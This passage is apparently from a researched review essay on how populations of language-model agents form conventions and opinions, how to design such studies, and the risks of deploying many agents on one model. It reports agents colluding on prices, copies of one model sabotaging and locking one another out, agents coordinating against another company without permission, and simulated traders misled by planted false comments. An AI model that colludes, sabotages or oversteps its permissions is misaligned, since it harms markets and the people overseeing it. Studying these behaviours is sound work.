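The term −xₖ counts agents that leave state k because an encounter changes their memory, and the sum counts agents that enter it. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j at a rate of xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first agent has memory k after the encounter. The model's dispositions affect the equation only through P, which is the same for every agent in a one-model population.

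Once all agents agree on a word, they keep using it unless disturbed, since each remembers only that word. This agreement is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. In most cases, agreement is stable either on both words or only on the favoured one. When both are stable, the result depends on where the population starts. Agents always start with empty memories, so a large enough population follows the same path to the same word each time. The other word could still survive if the population began in agreement on it.

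Llama had two exceptions, the pairs "old"/"young" and "less"/"more". Many large populations never agreed on one word from these pairs, so a large population doesn't guarantee a dominant norm.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) questions whether the predictable outcomes are norms at all, since repeated runs under the same conditions can't produce a different convention. On that view, agreement on "African" among 1,000 GPT-4o agents reflects something about GPT-4o, while the same agreement among three agents may be a convention that could have gone the other way. The final agreement would look the same in both cases.

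### Opinions can drift the same way

A disposition shared by all the agents can spread an opinion through a population, as well as an arbitrary name. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. All the agents in a population ran on the same model, either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B. The researchers varied how many agents began on each side and how often agents talked to those who shared their opinion.

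When populations started with 90 agents strongly disagreeing and 10 strongly agreeing, Gemma populations stayed close to 90:10 throughout. Llama populations moved towards agreement when agents talked only to the other side, and "agree" became the most common opinion. When agents talked mostly to their own side, most agents still disagreed.

Gemma's agents could be swayed, though. When the researchers told them what their neighbours thought, the small minority that agreed grew substantially, but only in the network where agents were linked solely to the other side. In such a network, the other 90 agents have only agreeing agents as neighbours, so they see unanimous agreement even though only 10% of the population agrees.

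Llama's result probably has more to do with a tendency to accept positive statements than with the merits of the argument. Cau and colleagues gave the positive opinion to the minority partly to check for this tendency, and Llama's drift is consistent with it.

### Whose label wins in a mixed population?

When agents run on different models, one model's convention can displace another's. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, and ran eight agents on each. Each model was assigned its own meaningless label, such as "fmhja", which filled its agents' 20 memory slots at the start. In each encounter, a speaker said one label and the listener stored it in place of its oldest entry. The prompt mentioned no reward and no goal of agreement.

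In all seven families, the population settled most often on the label of the most capable model. In populations with twelve agents on a larger model and twelve on a smaller one, the larger model's label was chosen in 83% of runs for Qwen 3.5, 81% for Claude 5, and 67% for both GPT-5 and Gemma 4. For three models of similar size from different families, the shares were 39%, 36% and 25%, too close to show a clear leader.

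Minegishi and colleagues think larger models win because they stick more closely to the majority label in their memory. If 12 of an agent's 20 memory entries are label A and 8 are label B, an agent that sampled from its memory at random would say A 60% of the time. Language models tend to say A more often than that, and the tendency is strongest in larger models. Agents on larger models therefore keep repeating their own label after hearing many others, while agents on smaller models begin to waver.

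The researchers call this tendency assertion strength and estimate it at 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52 for the three Gemma models. The ranking matched the win rates in all three families where they estimated it. But they estimated the strengths from the same runs they were trying to explain, and they leave open whether one could measure the strengths separately and use them to predict the winner.

A weaker label might gain on a stronger one if agents say it often enough. In their equation, one label gains on another if its strength multiplied by its share of what agents say is larger. The smallest Gemma model's label should therefore gain on the largest one's if agents say it at least 1.37 times as often. In a population of 24 with just these two models, starting with 14 agents on the small model would be enough. The experiments used equal numbers of each model, so they did not test this prediction.

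Some models may also have more influence than others over which names a group adopts. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups built on four models invented names for unfamiliar things. GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names that groups adopted, while an even split would give any two models about half. Speaking first doesn't explain this, since the agent that proposed the adopted name had spoken first in only 8 sessions.

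### Specialists move more, but end up agreeing less

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) compared populations of personas on one model with populations that mixed different models. They linked 48 agents in a network and asked them whether medical statements, such as one about an asthma drug, were correct. In each of ten rounds, agents saw a summary of their neighbours' answers and answered again. In some populations, all the agents ran on one general-purpose Llama model and were given 16 different roles, such as physician or chemist. In others, six agents ran on that model and the other 42 ran on 14 specialist versions, each fine-tuned on material such as clinical texts, mathematics or computer code.

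The researchers measured consensus as the share of agents that gave the most common answer. It rose by 3 to 4 percentage points in the persona populations and by 17 to 19 points in those with specialists. (In an earlier version based on 1,280 runs, half the present number, Savcisens and colleagues had described the specialists' effect as more than doubling the shift.)

Populations with specialists shifted more than persona populations but still agreed less after ten rounds. They had more room to shift because they started with only about 70% of agents giving the most common answer, while 65% of persona runs began with every agent in agreement. Giving one model different roles had produced too little disagreement for social influence to change much.

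In populations with specialists, some agents also had consistently more influence on their neighbours than others. Consistent differences between agents explained 5.8% of the variation in influence when the researchers assigned roles at random and 3.0% when roles matched the specialisms, but very little in populations without specialists. Savcisens and colleagues compare the influential agents to opinion leaders but say that the results don't establish a fixed hierarchy. The figures also don't show whether specialists led generalists or the reverse. Because all 15 models are Llama versions of the same size, the results may not apply to a society built on several developers' models.

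### Does the least persuadable model dominate?

If larger models win the naming game by holding on to their labels, the model that is hardest to persuade might have the most influence in any mixed society. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured persuadability directly in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. A model judged a text, for example as sarcastic or literal, then read another model's opposing answer and explanation, and judged the text again. An influence score of 0 means the model never changed its answer, and 1 means it always did.

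Persuasion scores varied about twice as much between listeners as between speakers, so how far a model moved depended more on its own susceptibility than on who was trying to persuade it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was the hardest model to move on sarcasm, with an average score of 0.28 as a listener. It was also a strong persuader, scoring between 0.53 and 0.89 against other models. Gemma 3 27B also persuaded others well, even though it was the most easily persuaded model.

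Confidence didn't keep models from changing their answers either. When asked about each sarcasm text ten times, Gemma gave the same answer every time for 99.95% of the texts, yet its score as a listener was 0.89. A model that seems to have a firm disposition when tested alone can therefore give it up after a single message.

Size gave no consistent advantage when a large and a small model from the same family disagreed. This seems to conflict with the naming game, but agents there exchanged only meaningless five-letter labels, whereas here they gave reasons. When the researchers swapped the explanations of GPT-OSS and Llama 70B, both models gave more weight to the one GPT-OSS had written, whichever agent presented it. A good explanation can therefore make up for a model's smaller size.

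Mixing models also changed how easy some of them were to persuade. GPT-OSS was harder for other models to persuade than for its own copies, while Llama 70B was easier for other models to persuade. But two copies of a model can disagree only on texts where its answers vary, and it should be easiest to persuade on those texts. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of facing a copy.

Experiments have shown that a bias shared by all the agents can make one norm win in a one-model population, and that a larger model's label usually wins when models from one family play a naming game together. The claim that the least persuadable model would dominate a mixed society is an inference, because Laustsen and colleagues studied single exchanges between two agents, and Minegishi and colleagues studied whole populations but not arguments. One could test this inference by measuring each model's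 persuadability in pairs, predicting which model's opinion will spread, and then running mixed populations with several compositions.

Even a successful prediction would cover only influence over a norm. Agents whose label becomes the convention in the naming game gain no credits, votes or authority from it, and the next convention could come from another model.

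## How can researchers tell a social effect from a trait of the model?

In the naming game, all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on the name M. This is strong evidence of how Llama 3.1 agents behave, but not of how other models do, and populations of Claude agents split 26 to 14. To learn about societies of agents more generally, researchers therefore need to test whether a result holds on other models. They also need controls that show whether the interaction produced the result or each agent would have behaved the same way alone.

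### Why more runs don't widen the claim

Suppose researchers run a simulation R times on each of M models and want to estimate the average result for language models in general. Call the variance between models B and the variance between runs on the same model W. The squared standard error of their estimate is roughly

B/M + W/(MR)

Extra runs shrink only the second term. With a single model, the first term stays at B however often the researchers repeat the simulation.

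In Lee's pricing experiment, the one-model markets had average collusion indices of 0.72, 0.79, 0.24 and −0.15, one for each of four models. Their mean is 0.40 and their standard deviation is about 0.44, so the standard error over models is 0.44 ÷ √4, or 0.22. With only four models, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors each way, from −0.30 to 1.10, which includes both full competition and a perfect cartel.

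The estimates for each model are far more precise. For Claude, the 95% interval is 0.70 to 0.88. If the claim covers only the average of these four models, the standard error is about 0.05.

Working back from Lee's intervals, the standard deviation is about 0.43 between models and 0.48 between runs. Here is what 80 runs would buy under different plans:

| Models | Runs on each | Standard error for models in general |
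|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.07 |

Even an unlimited number of runs on the same four models would lower the error only from 0.22 to 0.21. For a fixed total number of runs, using each model once gives the smallest error, but researchers then can't tell an unusual model from an unlucky run, so it is worth running each model a few times.

These figures assume that the researchers drew their models at random from the population they want to describe, but Lee deliberately picked cheap ones. The population is also unclear, since "language models in general" could mean every released model or the models people use, weighted by use. Models from one family resemble each other, so sixteen models from four families would provide less information than sixteen unrelated models. The 0.22 is a rough guide and doesn't account for any bias in the choice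 of models.

Counting individual decisions as separate observations makes the problem worse. Each of Lee's runs contains 800 prices, so 20 runs on one model contain 16,000. Lee treated each run as one observation because different stretches of the same run had very similar outcomes (correlations of 0.75 to 0.99). Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that a single model's responses are not independent and that treating them as if they were produces false positives.

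How many models a study needs depends on what it measures. In Lee's markets, each of which used a single model, differences between models account for about 44% of the variance among runs. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models on memory tasks, reports corresponding shares of 4% for one kind of rating, 36% for a type of hallucination and 49% for recognition accuracy. Testing one model would have been nearly enough for the rating but badly misleading for recognition accuracy, and a researcher with only one model can't tell how much a given measure varies between models.

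### The model can change what other settings do

If models differ only in their starting level, so that a change in the rules or the network has the same effect on all of them, an experimenter can use a single model and still learn something general.

Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, tested this on a simulated social network. They ran it 595 times with random values for seven settings, including the base model, the number of agents (64 to 4,096) and the shape of the network. Each population ran on one of four small open models, which the researchers had fine-tuned on social media posts. The agents answered divisive survey questions at regular intervals.

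The choice of base model explained 9% of the variation in how much consensus changed. That was more than any other setting (the next explained 3%), but most of the variation came from chance or from combinations of settings. The base model also explained 27% of the variation in how easily a classifier recognised the posts as AI-written.

The bigger problem for one-model studies is that the same change in setup can affect one model and not another. In some runs, the agents could see their own earlier survey answers. On Qwen, consensus fell by 0.107 when they couldn't see them and by only 0.004 when they could. On Minitaur, a version of Llama trained to imitate human decisions, it fell by 0.095 either way. Researchers who tested only Qwen would conclude that reminding agents of their opinions stabilises a society, while those who tested only Minitaur would conclude that it has no effect.

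Some of the difference between models may have little to do with social influence. The populations that started with the most agreement also lost the most:

| Model | Consensus at the start | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur | 0.86 | −0.095 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.85 | −0.055 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.79 | −0.027 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.73 | +0.025 |

If a population begins near full agreement, its agreement can rise only slightly but can fall a lot. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues list this among their paper's limitations.

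Even the layout of a prompt can have different effects on different models, as Ye and colleagues found when they reformatted a persona in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, followed this up with more comparisons, using 30 runs for each condition. The table shows the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other:

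| Model | Persona as a list instead of prose | Persona as a table instead of prose | Moral language instead of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | +19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | −9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 | +2 |

The list changes the wording as well as the layout. The prose version ends with "while staying competitive", which the list turns into a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive". But the table contains the same instruction as the list, and GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

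Ye and colleagues propose an audit called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations). Researchers state their claim, list the choices that might affect it and decide in advance how much the result may change before the claim fails. They then vary those choices and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, dependent on implementation or inconclusive.

When a result depends on a choice in the simulation's setup, researchers need to ask whether that choice is part of what the claim is about. If echo chambers form only where like-minded people are already linked, that is a finding about echo chambers. If cooperation collapses when someone adds bullet points, the claim depends on the implementation, as was judged to be the case for stable cooperation among GPT-5.2 agents. The base model is an implementation detail in a claim about how societies reach agreement, but it is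 part of the subject in a claim about one company's agents.

### Did the agents influence one another?

Testing more models shows how widely a result holds, but a result could hold on every model even if interaction played no part in producing it. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) offers two measurements that help researchers tell whether interaction contributed.

The coupling gain measures how far a neighbour's stated opinion moves an agent. The agent holds an opinion from 0 to 100, sees a neighbour's number and gives an updated opinion. The experimenter varies the neighbour's number, and the coupling gain is the slope of the agent's answer against it. An agent that ignores its neighbour scores 0, and one that adopts the neighbour's view scores 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.15, with Qwen, Gemini and GPT-5.5 in between. If the neighbour's number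 rises by 10 points, DeepSeek's answer rises by about 4 and Claude's by 1.5.

Yang also presented the number without attributing it to anyone, and the slopes hardly changed. In this comparison, the slope on DeepSeek was 0.50 without attribution and 0.47 with it, and the slope on Claude was 0.09 without attribution and 0.11 with it. The agents were responding to the number, and whether it came from a neighbour made little difference.

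The other measurement is a test for artefacts. The experimenter starts the same society from several different average opinions and sees where it ends up. If the model has its own opinion p and pulls the group towards it with strength κ, then

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

Plotting final averages against starting averages gives a line with slope 1 − κ. A slope near 1 means the group's starting opinions decided the outcome, while a slope near 0 means the group ends at the model's own opinion wherever it started.

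On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude societies had a slope of −0.07, so κ was about 1. A Claude agent asked alone rated the claim at about 2 out of 100, and the societies started at 48 on average. The formula therefore predicts a fall of 46 points, and the measured fall was 46.2. Ratings fell by about as much in GPT-5.5 societies, by 18 points in DeepSeek societies, and not at all in Gemini societies. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, societies of all four models stayed close to their starting average.

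Opinions on a flat Earth might just cluster at the bottom of the scale, so Yang also used facts with answers in the middle, such as the share of the Earth's surface that is water (about 71%). Qwen societies that started at 15 rose to that figure and those that started at 90 fell to it, while DeepSeek and Gemini societies kept their starting averages.

Yang uses these results to reinterpret a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, who attributed consensus among agents to a built-in tendency towards accuracy. That explanation fits some models when the topic is a settled fact, but on debatable topics the outcome depends on the group's initial opinions.

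The test has gaps. A society in which no agent changes its mind also has a slope of 1, so researchers must also check that opinions moved closer together. A slope of 0 doesn't rule out influence, since agents might have persuaded one another with good arguments. Asking isolated agents the same question the same number of times would show how far they drift without discussion. Averaging is itself a trait of the model, as Gemini's flat-Earth societies show, so passing the test doesn't mean that people or other models would behave the same way.

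### Testing agents alone, but in the right situation

A test of single agents can mislead if it doesn't resemble the society. When Yang put six agents in a written discussion, Claude and GPT-5.5 converged almost completely, although they had responded least to one neighbour's number. DeepSeek had responded most, but stayed split. A test of how far an agent moved after reading written opinions from a whole group predicted these results much better. Across 16 models, that movement had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread of opinions. How persuadable each model is in pairs may therefore be a poor guide to which model will dominate a mixed society.

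Scripted partners are another useful control. In the follow-up study, Ye and colleagues had each model play against a copy of itself and against four simple programs, such as one that always defects and one that copies the last move. On GPT-5.2, writing the persona as a list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against the programs and by 75 against a copy. Writing it as a table changed cooperation by 59 points against the programs and by only one against a copy. This suggests that playing against a copy can magnify one effect of a prompt and nearly erase another on the same model.

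The comparison is flawed, though, because the prompt described the two kinds of partner differently. It described a copy as a model with the same prompt framing, and a program as a player that followed a fixed policy. GPT-5.2 may have cooperated with its copy because it expected a similar player to cooperate, so the description could account for part of the gap. A clean version would use the same words in both cases.

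Sometimes the most useful control is to check the agents' answers before they interact. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also ran their network on Qwen without the social media training. On two of the three survey questions, every agent had given the same answer before the first post, so the 96% agreement between linked agents is weak evidence of an echo chamber.

When solo agents do lean one way, the social effect is the difference between the group's bias and the bias of the same agents alone. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* reports that debate can amplify a single model's bias, with a sharp shift to collective bias once conformity passes a threshold. For behaviour that unfolds over time, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a group has structure beyond that of its separate members. Copies that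 react to the same event at the same moment will look coordinated even if they ignore each other.

### An experiment on composition

The ten Claude agents that approved 98% of votes were voting on their own proposals. A better experiment would give every population the same list of proposals, including some bad ones.

Each agent would first vote on the whole list alone. If Claude agents approve 98% of the proposals alone, the town's near-unanimity can be explained without a social effect. If they approve 70% alone and 98% together, something about the group setting raised approval by 28 percentage points. To find the cause, the experimenter could show an agent messages recorded in another run. The agent would then read the same kind of arguments but could not influence the agents making them.

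Next, the experimenter would run the town with Claude and a second model in ratios of 10:0, 7:3, 5:5, 3:7 and 0:10, and record each model's votes separately. Both one-model towns are needed as baselines. Suppose that in these towns Claude agents vote to approve 98% of the time and the other model's agents 50% of the time. If neither model behaves differently in a mixed town, and all agents vote equally often, 74% of the votes in a 5:5 town will be approvals. A different figure would mean that mixing changed how at least one model votes, and the separate records would show which. This kind of average is a poor benchmark for outcomes such as profit, which can rise and then fall as prices increase, so it is safer to compare the behaviour itself.

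Roles have to rotate between the models. In the 5:5 town, two arrangements are enough for each model to hold every job once. In uneven towns, the software can assign jobs at random in each run, as Lee did with the sellers' positions. Researchers should show the model names in half the runs and hide them in the rest. Using false names, as in Del Giudice and colleagues' elections, would be a useful third setting.

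In the analysis, each run supplies one number per measure. The Claude town's 332 votes all come from one run, so they count as one observation of a town, not 332.

All this would still describe only one pair of models. Across Lee's six pairs, the effect of mixing on the collusion index ranged from −0.36 to +0.25 and averaged −0.04, so a researcher who tested only one pair could have concluded that mixing raises collusion, lowers it or has no effect. The six pairs also aren't independent trials, because they were built from four models and each model appears in three pairs. Testing one pair takes 200 runs, with 20 runs for each combination of five compositions and two label settings. Researchers who want to make a general claim on a limited budget should cut the runs per composition before they cut the number of models.

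### When one model is the right choice

A good objection to adding other models is that it can make the simulation less like the real system. If a company plans to deploy twenty agents on one model, the obvious way to find out what they will do is to simulate twenty agents on that model.

The objection is right when the claim is only about that model. The variance between models then drops out of the formula, so the error depends only on the runs, and more runs reduce it. Four times as many runs of Lee's all-Claude market would roughly halve the width of its interval.

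The simulated model has to be the same version as the deployed one, however, and a matching name doesn't guarantee that. Lin cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions, and notes that developers update models without announcing it. The prompts and tools have to match as well, because even a bullet list can change how much agents cooperate. Results can also fail to repeat for reasons nobody has identified. In Ye and colleagues' first paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised a measure of like-minded interaction by 0.030, from 0.247 to 0.277. In their second paper, the same change raised it by 0.001.

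The deployed agents must also deal only with one another. Lee's market had an average index of 0.24 with four DeepSeek sellers and 0.73 when Gemini ran two of the four. A company that tested its DeepSeek pricing agents only against each other would have missed the higher index.

Even when these conditions hold, a one-model simulation shows what will happen but not why. If the simulated agents collude, the company needs to know whether to change the rules or the model. Running another model under the same rules is a direct way to find out.

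One model is enough to show that a behavior is possible. Two GPT-4 agents kept prices high without being told to collude, which shows that language models can do this, even if other models do not. Ye and colleagues likewise ask for only modest checks when a simulation explores a possibility, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a mechanism, and the strongest when it informs policy.

The objection does not support simulations that use agents as stand-ins for people. A one-model simulation is faithful to a company's agents because they also share a model, but it misrepresents a human town, where people are not uniform in that way.

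## What does monoculture imply for real deployments on a few models?

The experiments so far suggest that if a company runs all its agents on one model, the agents will often make the same choices and the same mistakes. Whether this does any harm depends on which agents interact, what information they share and what rules they act under. Researchers know much less about these conditions than about the models.

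### How concentrated is the use of models?

Large companies spend most of their language-model budgets on very few developers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, found that OpenAI received about 56% of this spending and that 44% of the companies used Anthropic's models in production. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, the survey covered 100 chief information officers, who expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Menlo Ventures (2025), another investor, measured production use instead of spending and found that Anthropic led in mid-2025 with 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%.

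The picture is very different on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 69% of the tokens attributed to a named model, and that no provider had a clear lead. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) put the share of Chinese labs among the top vendors at 52% in April, up from 15% a year earlier.

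Prices could explain much of the difference, because some vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more than others'. A vendor that supplied a tenth of the tokens at 20 times everyone else's price would receive 69% of the spending. OpenRouter also doesn't cover a lot of corporate use. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* treats the gateways that companies run behind their own firewalls as a separate category.

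None of these figures is a count of agents. Dataconomy reports that agent workflows produce more than half of OpenRouter's output tokens, but one busy agent can use as many tokens as a thousand idle ones. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and then drops sharply, and concluded that people still direct most of it. That pattern shows when people use AI, but not how many agents they start or whether those agents interact.

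Even a full count of agents wouldn't show who meets whom, because agents don't meet at random. If they did, and if spending shares stood for agents, two agents from the companies in a16z's survey would both run on OpenAI's models about 31% of the time (0.56²). With Menlo's shares, two agents would have the same developer a little over 21% of the time. Inside one organisation, agents may nearly always meet others running on the same model, since Reid and colleagues describe a single shared model as the status quo there. But EMARKETER notes that companies often use Claude alongside OpenAI's models, and agents from different companies will presumably meet in mixtures that nobody planned.

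### What Moltbook's records leave out

Moltbook, a social platform where tens of thousands of AI agents post publicly, may contain such mixtures, but its records don't identify the models the agents run on. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that one agent can use several models, and that owners keep the configuration files on private machines that the platform can't read. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses an archive of 90,704 active agents and confirms that it contains no model identities.

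*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tried to identify which models agents ran on by searching 10,465 agents' self-introductions for model names. The search assigned 1,014 agents to Claude and 35 to GPT. Another 2,359 matched only OpenClaw, the software that connects agents to the platform and can use many different models, and 6,696 matched nothing. Even the matches are doubtful, because an agent can mention Claude without running on it, and in Del Giudice and colleagues' test, models without a label in their prompt usually named the wrong family.

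Yee and Koh sorted 93.5% of the agents into a barely active periphery, while fewer than a hundred served as major hubs. If most of the hubs ran on one model, that would be striking evidence of dominance outside the laboratory, but the archive can't show whether they did.

### Traders that make the same mistakes

The evidence closest to deployment therefore still comes from simulations. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies traders in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value the researchers set. It divides each trade into a part that pushes the price towards the true value and a remainder. If the remainders are correlated, they don't cancel out as more traders join, just as many correlated votes count as only a few independent ones.

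To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, but having the same developer made no clear difference. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over many models could not bring it below 0.010. By this measure, averaging over an unlimited number of such traders reduces the variance about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

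Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures, but their test of this is weak. They list two models from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs shared a developer. Weaker models' trades may also contain more random noise, which lowers any measured correlation, so part of the trend could come from stronger models answering more consistently rather than more alike.

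They then ran a market for 100 rounds, in which the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market combined traders on one language model with traders that bought and sold at random. As the share of language-model traders grew, the price followed the true value more closely. With no random traders, the average error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively whenever the price looked wrong. When a model interprets good information correctly, prices are more accurate if all its copies act on that information together.

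Shared misinformation reversed the effect. In every round, all the traders read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower value. The average error rose with the share of language-model traders and reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three when the comments were neutral.

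The experiment shows that copies of a model can misprice an asset together when they all read the same false claims. Ross and colleagues infer that a mixture of models would do the same, because in their theory mixing removes the errors that come from a shared model but not those that come from shared information. The experiment didn't test this, since no market contained two different language models. Applying the result to real markets also requires an inference. In the simulation, only random traders could trade against the copies, whereas a real market has people and firms that read other sources and would profit from buying an underpriced asset.

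### Fifty shippers with the same favourite

In freight, many similar agents run into a physical limit, because a carrier can take only so many loads. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the first one with room. Carriers that had to turn loads away raised their prices.

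On the first day, before they had any history, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all chose the same carrier most often from a fixed set, and it received between 19 and 38 of the 50 first choices. In GPT markets, the three most popular carriers together received 79% of first choices on average.

That agreement didn't last. The top three carriers' share fell over about a week and settled at 42%, compared with 18% if agents chose at random. In one run, the favourite's price reached the maximum within 13 days and its share fell from 74% to about 12%. When the researchers made prices respond only a fifth as fast, the favourite lost its position more slowly but ended up with about the same share, so the capacity limits seem to have caused most of the shift to other carriers. The shift left shippers paying more, with average prices rising from 0.53 to 0.96.

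A market without capacity limits might never correct itself. If fifty agents all recommend the same software library, it can serve everyone, so no queue or price rise would push the fifty-first agent towards another. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test this; it is an inference from the freight result.

Splitting the shippers almost evenly among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect on market concentration. The top three carriers had a 41% share in the mixed market and 46% in the GPT-only market, a difference that could be chance with only five mixed runs. The 41% is also close to the average of the three one-model markets, since the top three carriers had 51% with Gemini and between 25% and 31% with Claude. The Claude-only market was the least concentrated, so a company worried about concentration would have done better to choose Claude than to mix models.

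Changing what the agents could see worked better than changing the models. When the prompt included each carrier's remaining capacity for the day, the top three carriers' share fell to 29% and the shippers' average gain per load roughly doubled. Showing agents fewer carriers also kept concentration low. However, all fifty agents used the same prompt template, so Ezaki and colleagues describe the first-day agreement as an upper bound. Real companies would have their own prompts and contracts.

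### Copies of Claude in a shared workplace

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests with less rigid tasks. In one, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them named their working copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity. Checking the queue often would be sensible for a single agent, but because every agent did it, they flooded the queue with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

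Agents did not always behave alike. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for software flaws and a forum where they could talk, the agents came to specialise in different kinds of flaw.

Anthropic also tested pricing among three to eight sellers with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profit. Sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Those without one used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this matching as collusion too, but it gives no profit figures, and identical prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price, just above cost, if they competed fiercely.

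Sharing a model did not make agents allies when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. The outcome depended heavily on the model. In 98% of the runs on Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, although some had first locked the others out. Most runs on the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

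These tests used only Anthropic's models and included no mixed groups, so they can't show whether copies of one model collude or fight more than different models would.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a July 2026 incident outside the laboratory in which many OpenAI agents, running on several of the company's models, coordinated without permission against another company. Because several models took part and the agents influenced one another, the case can't separate the effect of a shared base model from the effects of similar training and of contact between agents.

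### Which steps are shown and which are inferred?

The argument that monoculture endangers real deployments needs several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Large companies buy mostly from a few developers | Shown by surveys, though token counts differ |
| Copies with the same task and prompt act alike | Shown in experiments |
| Copies still act alike when different firms write their prompts and supply their data | Inferred |
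| Agents on the same model often deal with one another | Inferred |
| Their similarity can damage a market | Shown in simulations, inferred for real markets |

The third step is probably partly true. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than in its tests, because they will have different backgrounds, but still to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. In earlier experiments, personas made agents less similar, but the agents were still more alike than people are. But a persona is a much smaller change than a different company's data and tools, and nobody has measured how those affect similarity.

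### Is monoculture bad in itself?

Several official and semi-official bodies treat shared models as a hazard. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in Australia, use the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where one unusual input makes all of a system's agents fail together. In finance, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that regulators and economists have warned of correlated behaviour from common models and data, and cites a measurement in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warning that institutions using similar models may start to behave alike and be harder to supervise.

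In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, alleging that the landlords used it to share confidential data and align their rents. Two sellers using the same base model need not share any data, so it isn't clear how far the reasoning in that case would apply to them.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture is bad as such. (Manish Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that a shared ranking can lead to worse hires.) They mainly discuss hiring, and first argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one under any system. This is their reply to the fear that one algorithm used everywhere will shut the same people out of every job. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and nothing is known about the rankings. A given candidate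 misses out in two of the six possible orders if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of 36 combinations if each firm has its own, which is a third in both cases.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Many independent algorithms together hold more information than one algorithm of the same quality, and in their simulations the independent algorithms led to better hires. But a single algorithm that averaged all the others' estimates did better still. Building one may be impractical, since somebody would have to collect all the information held by the separate algorithms.

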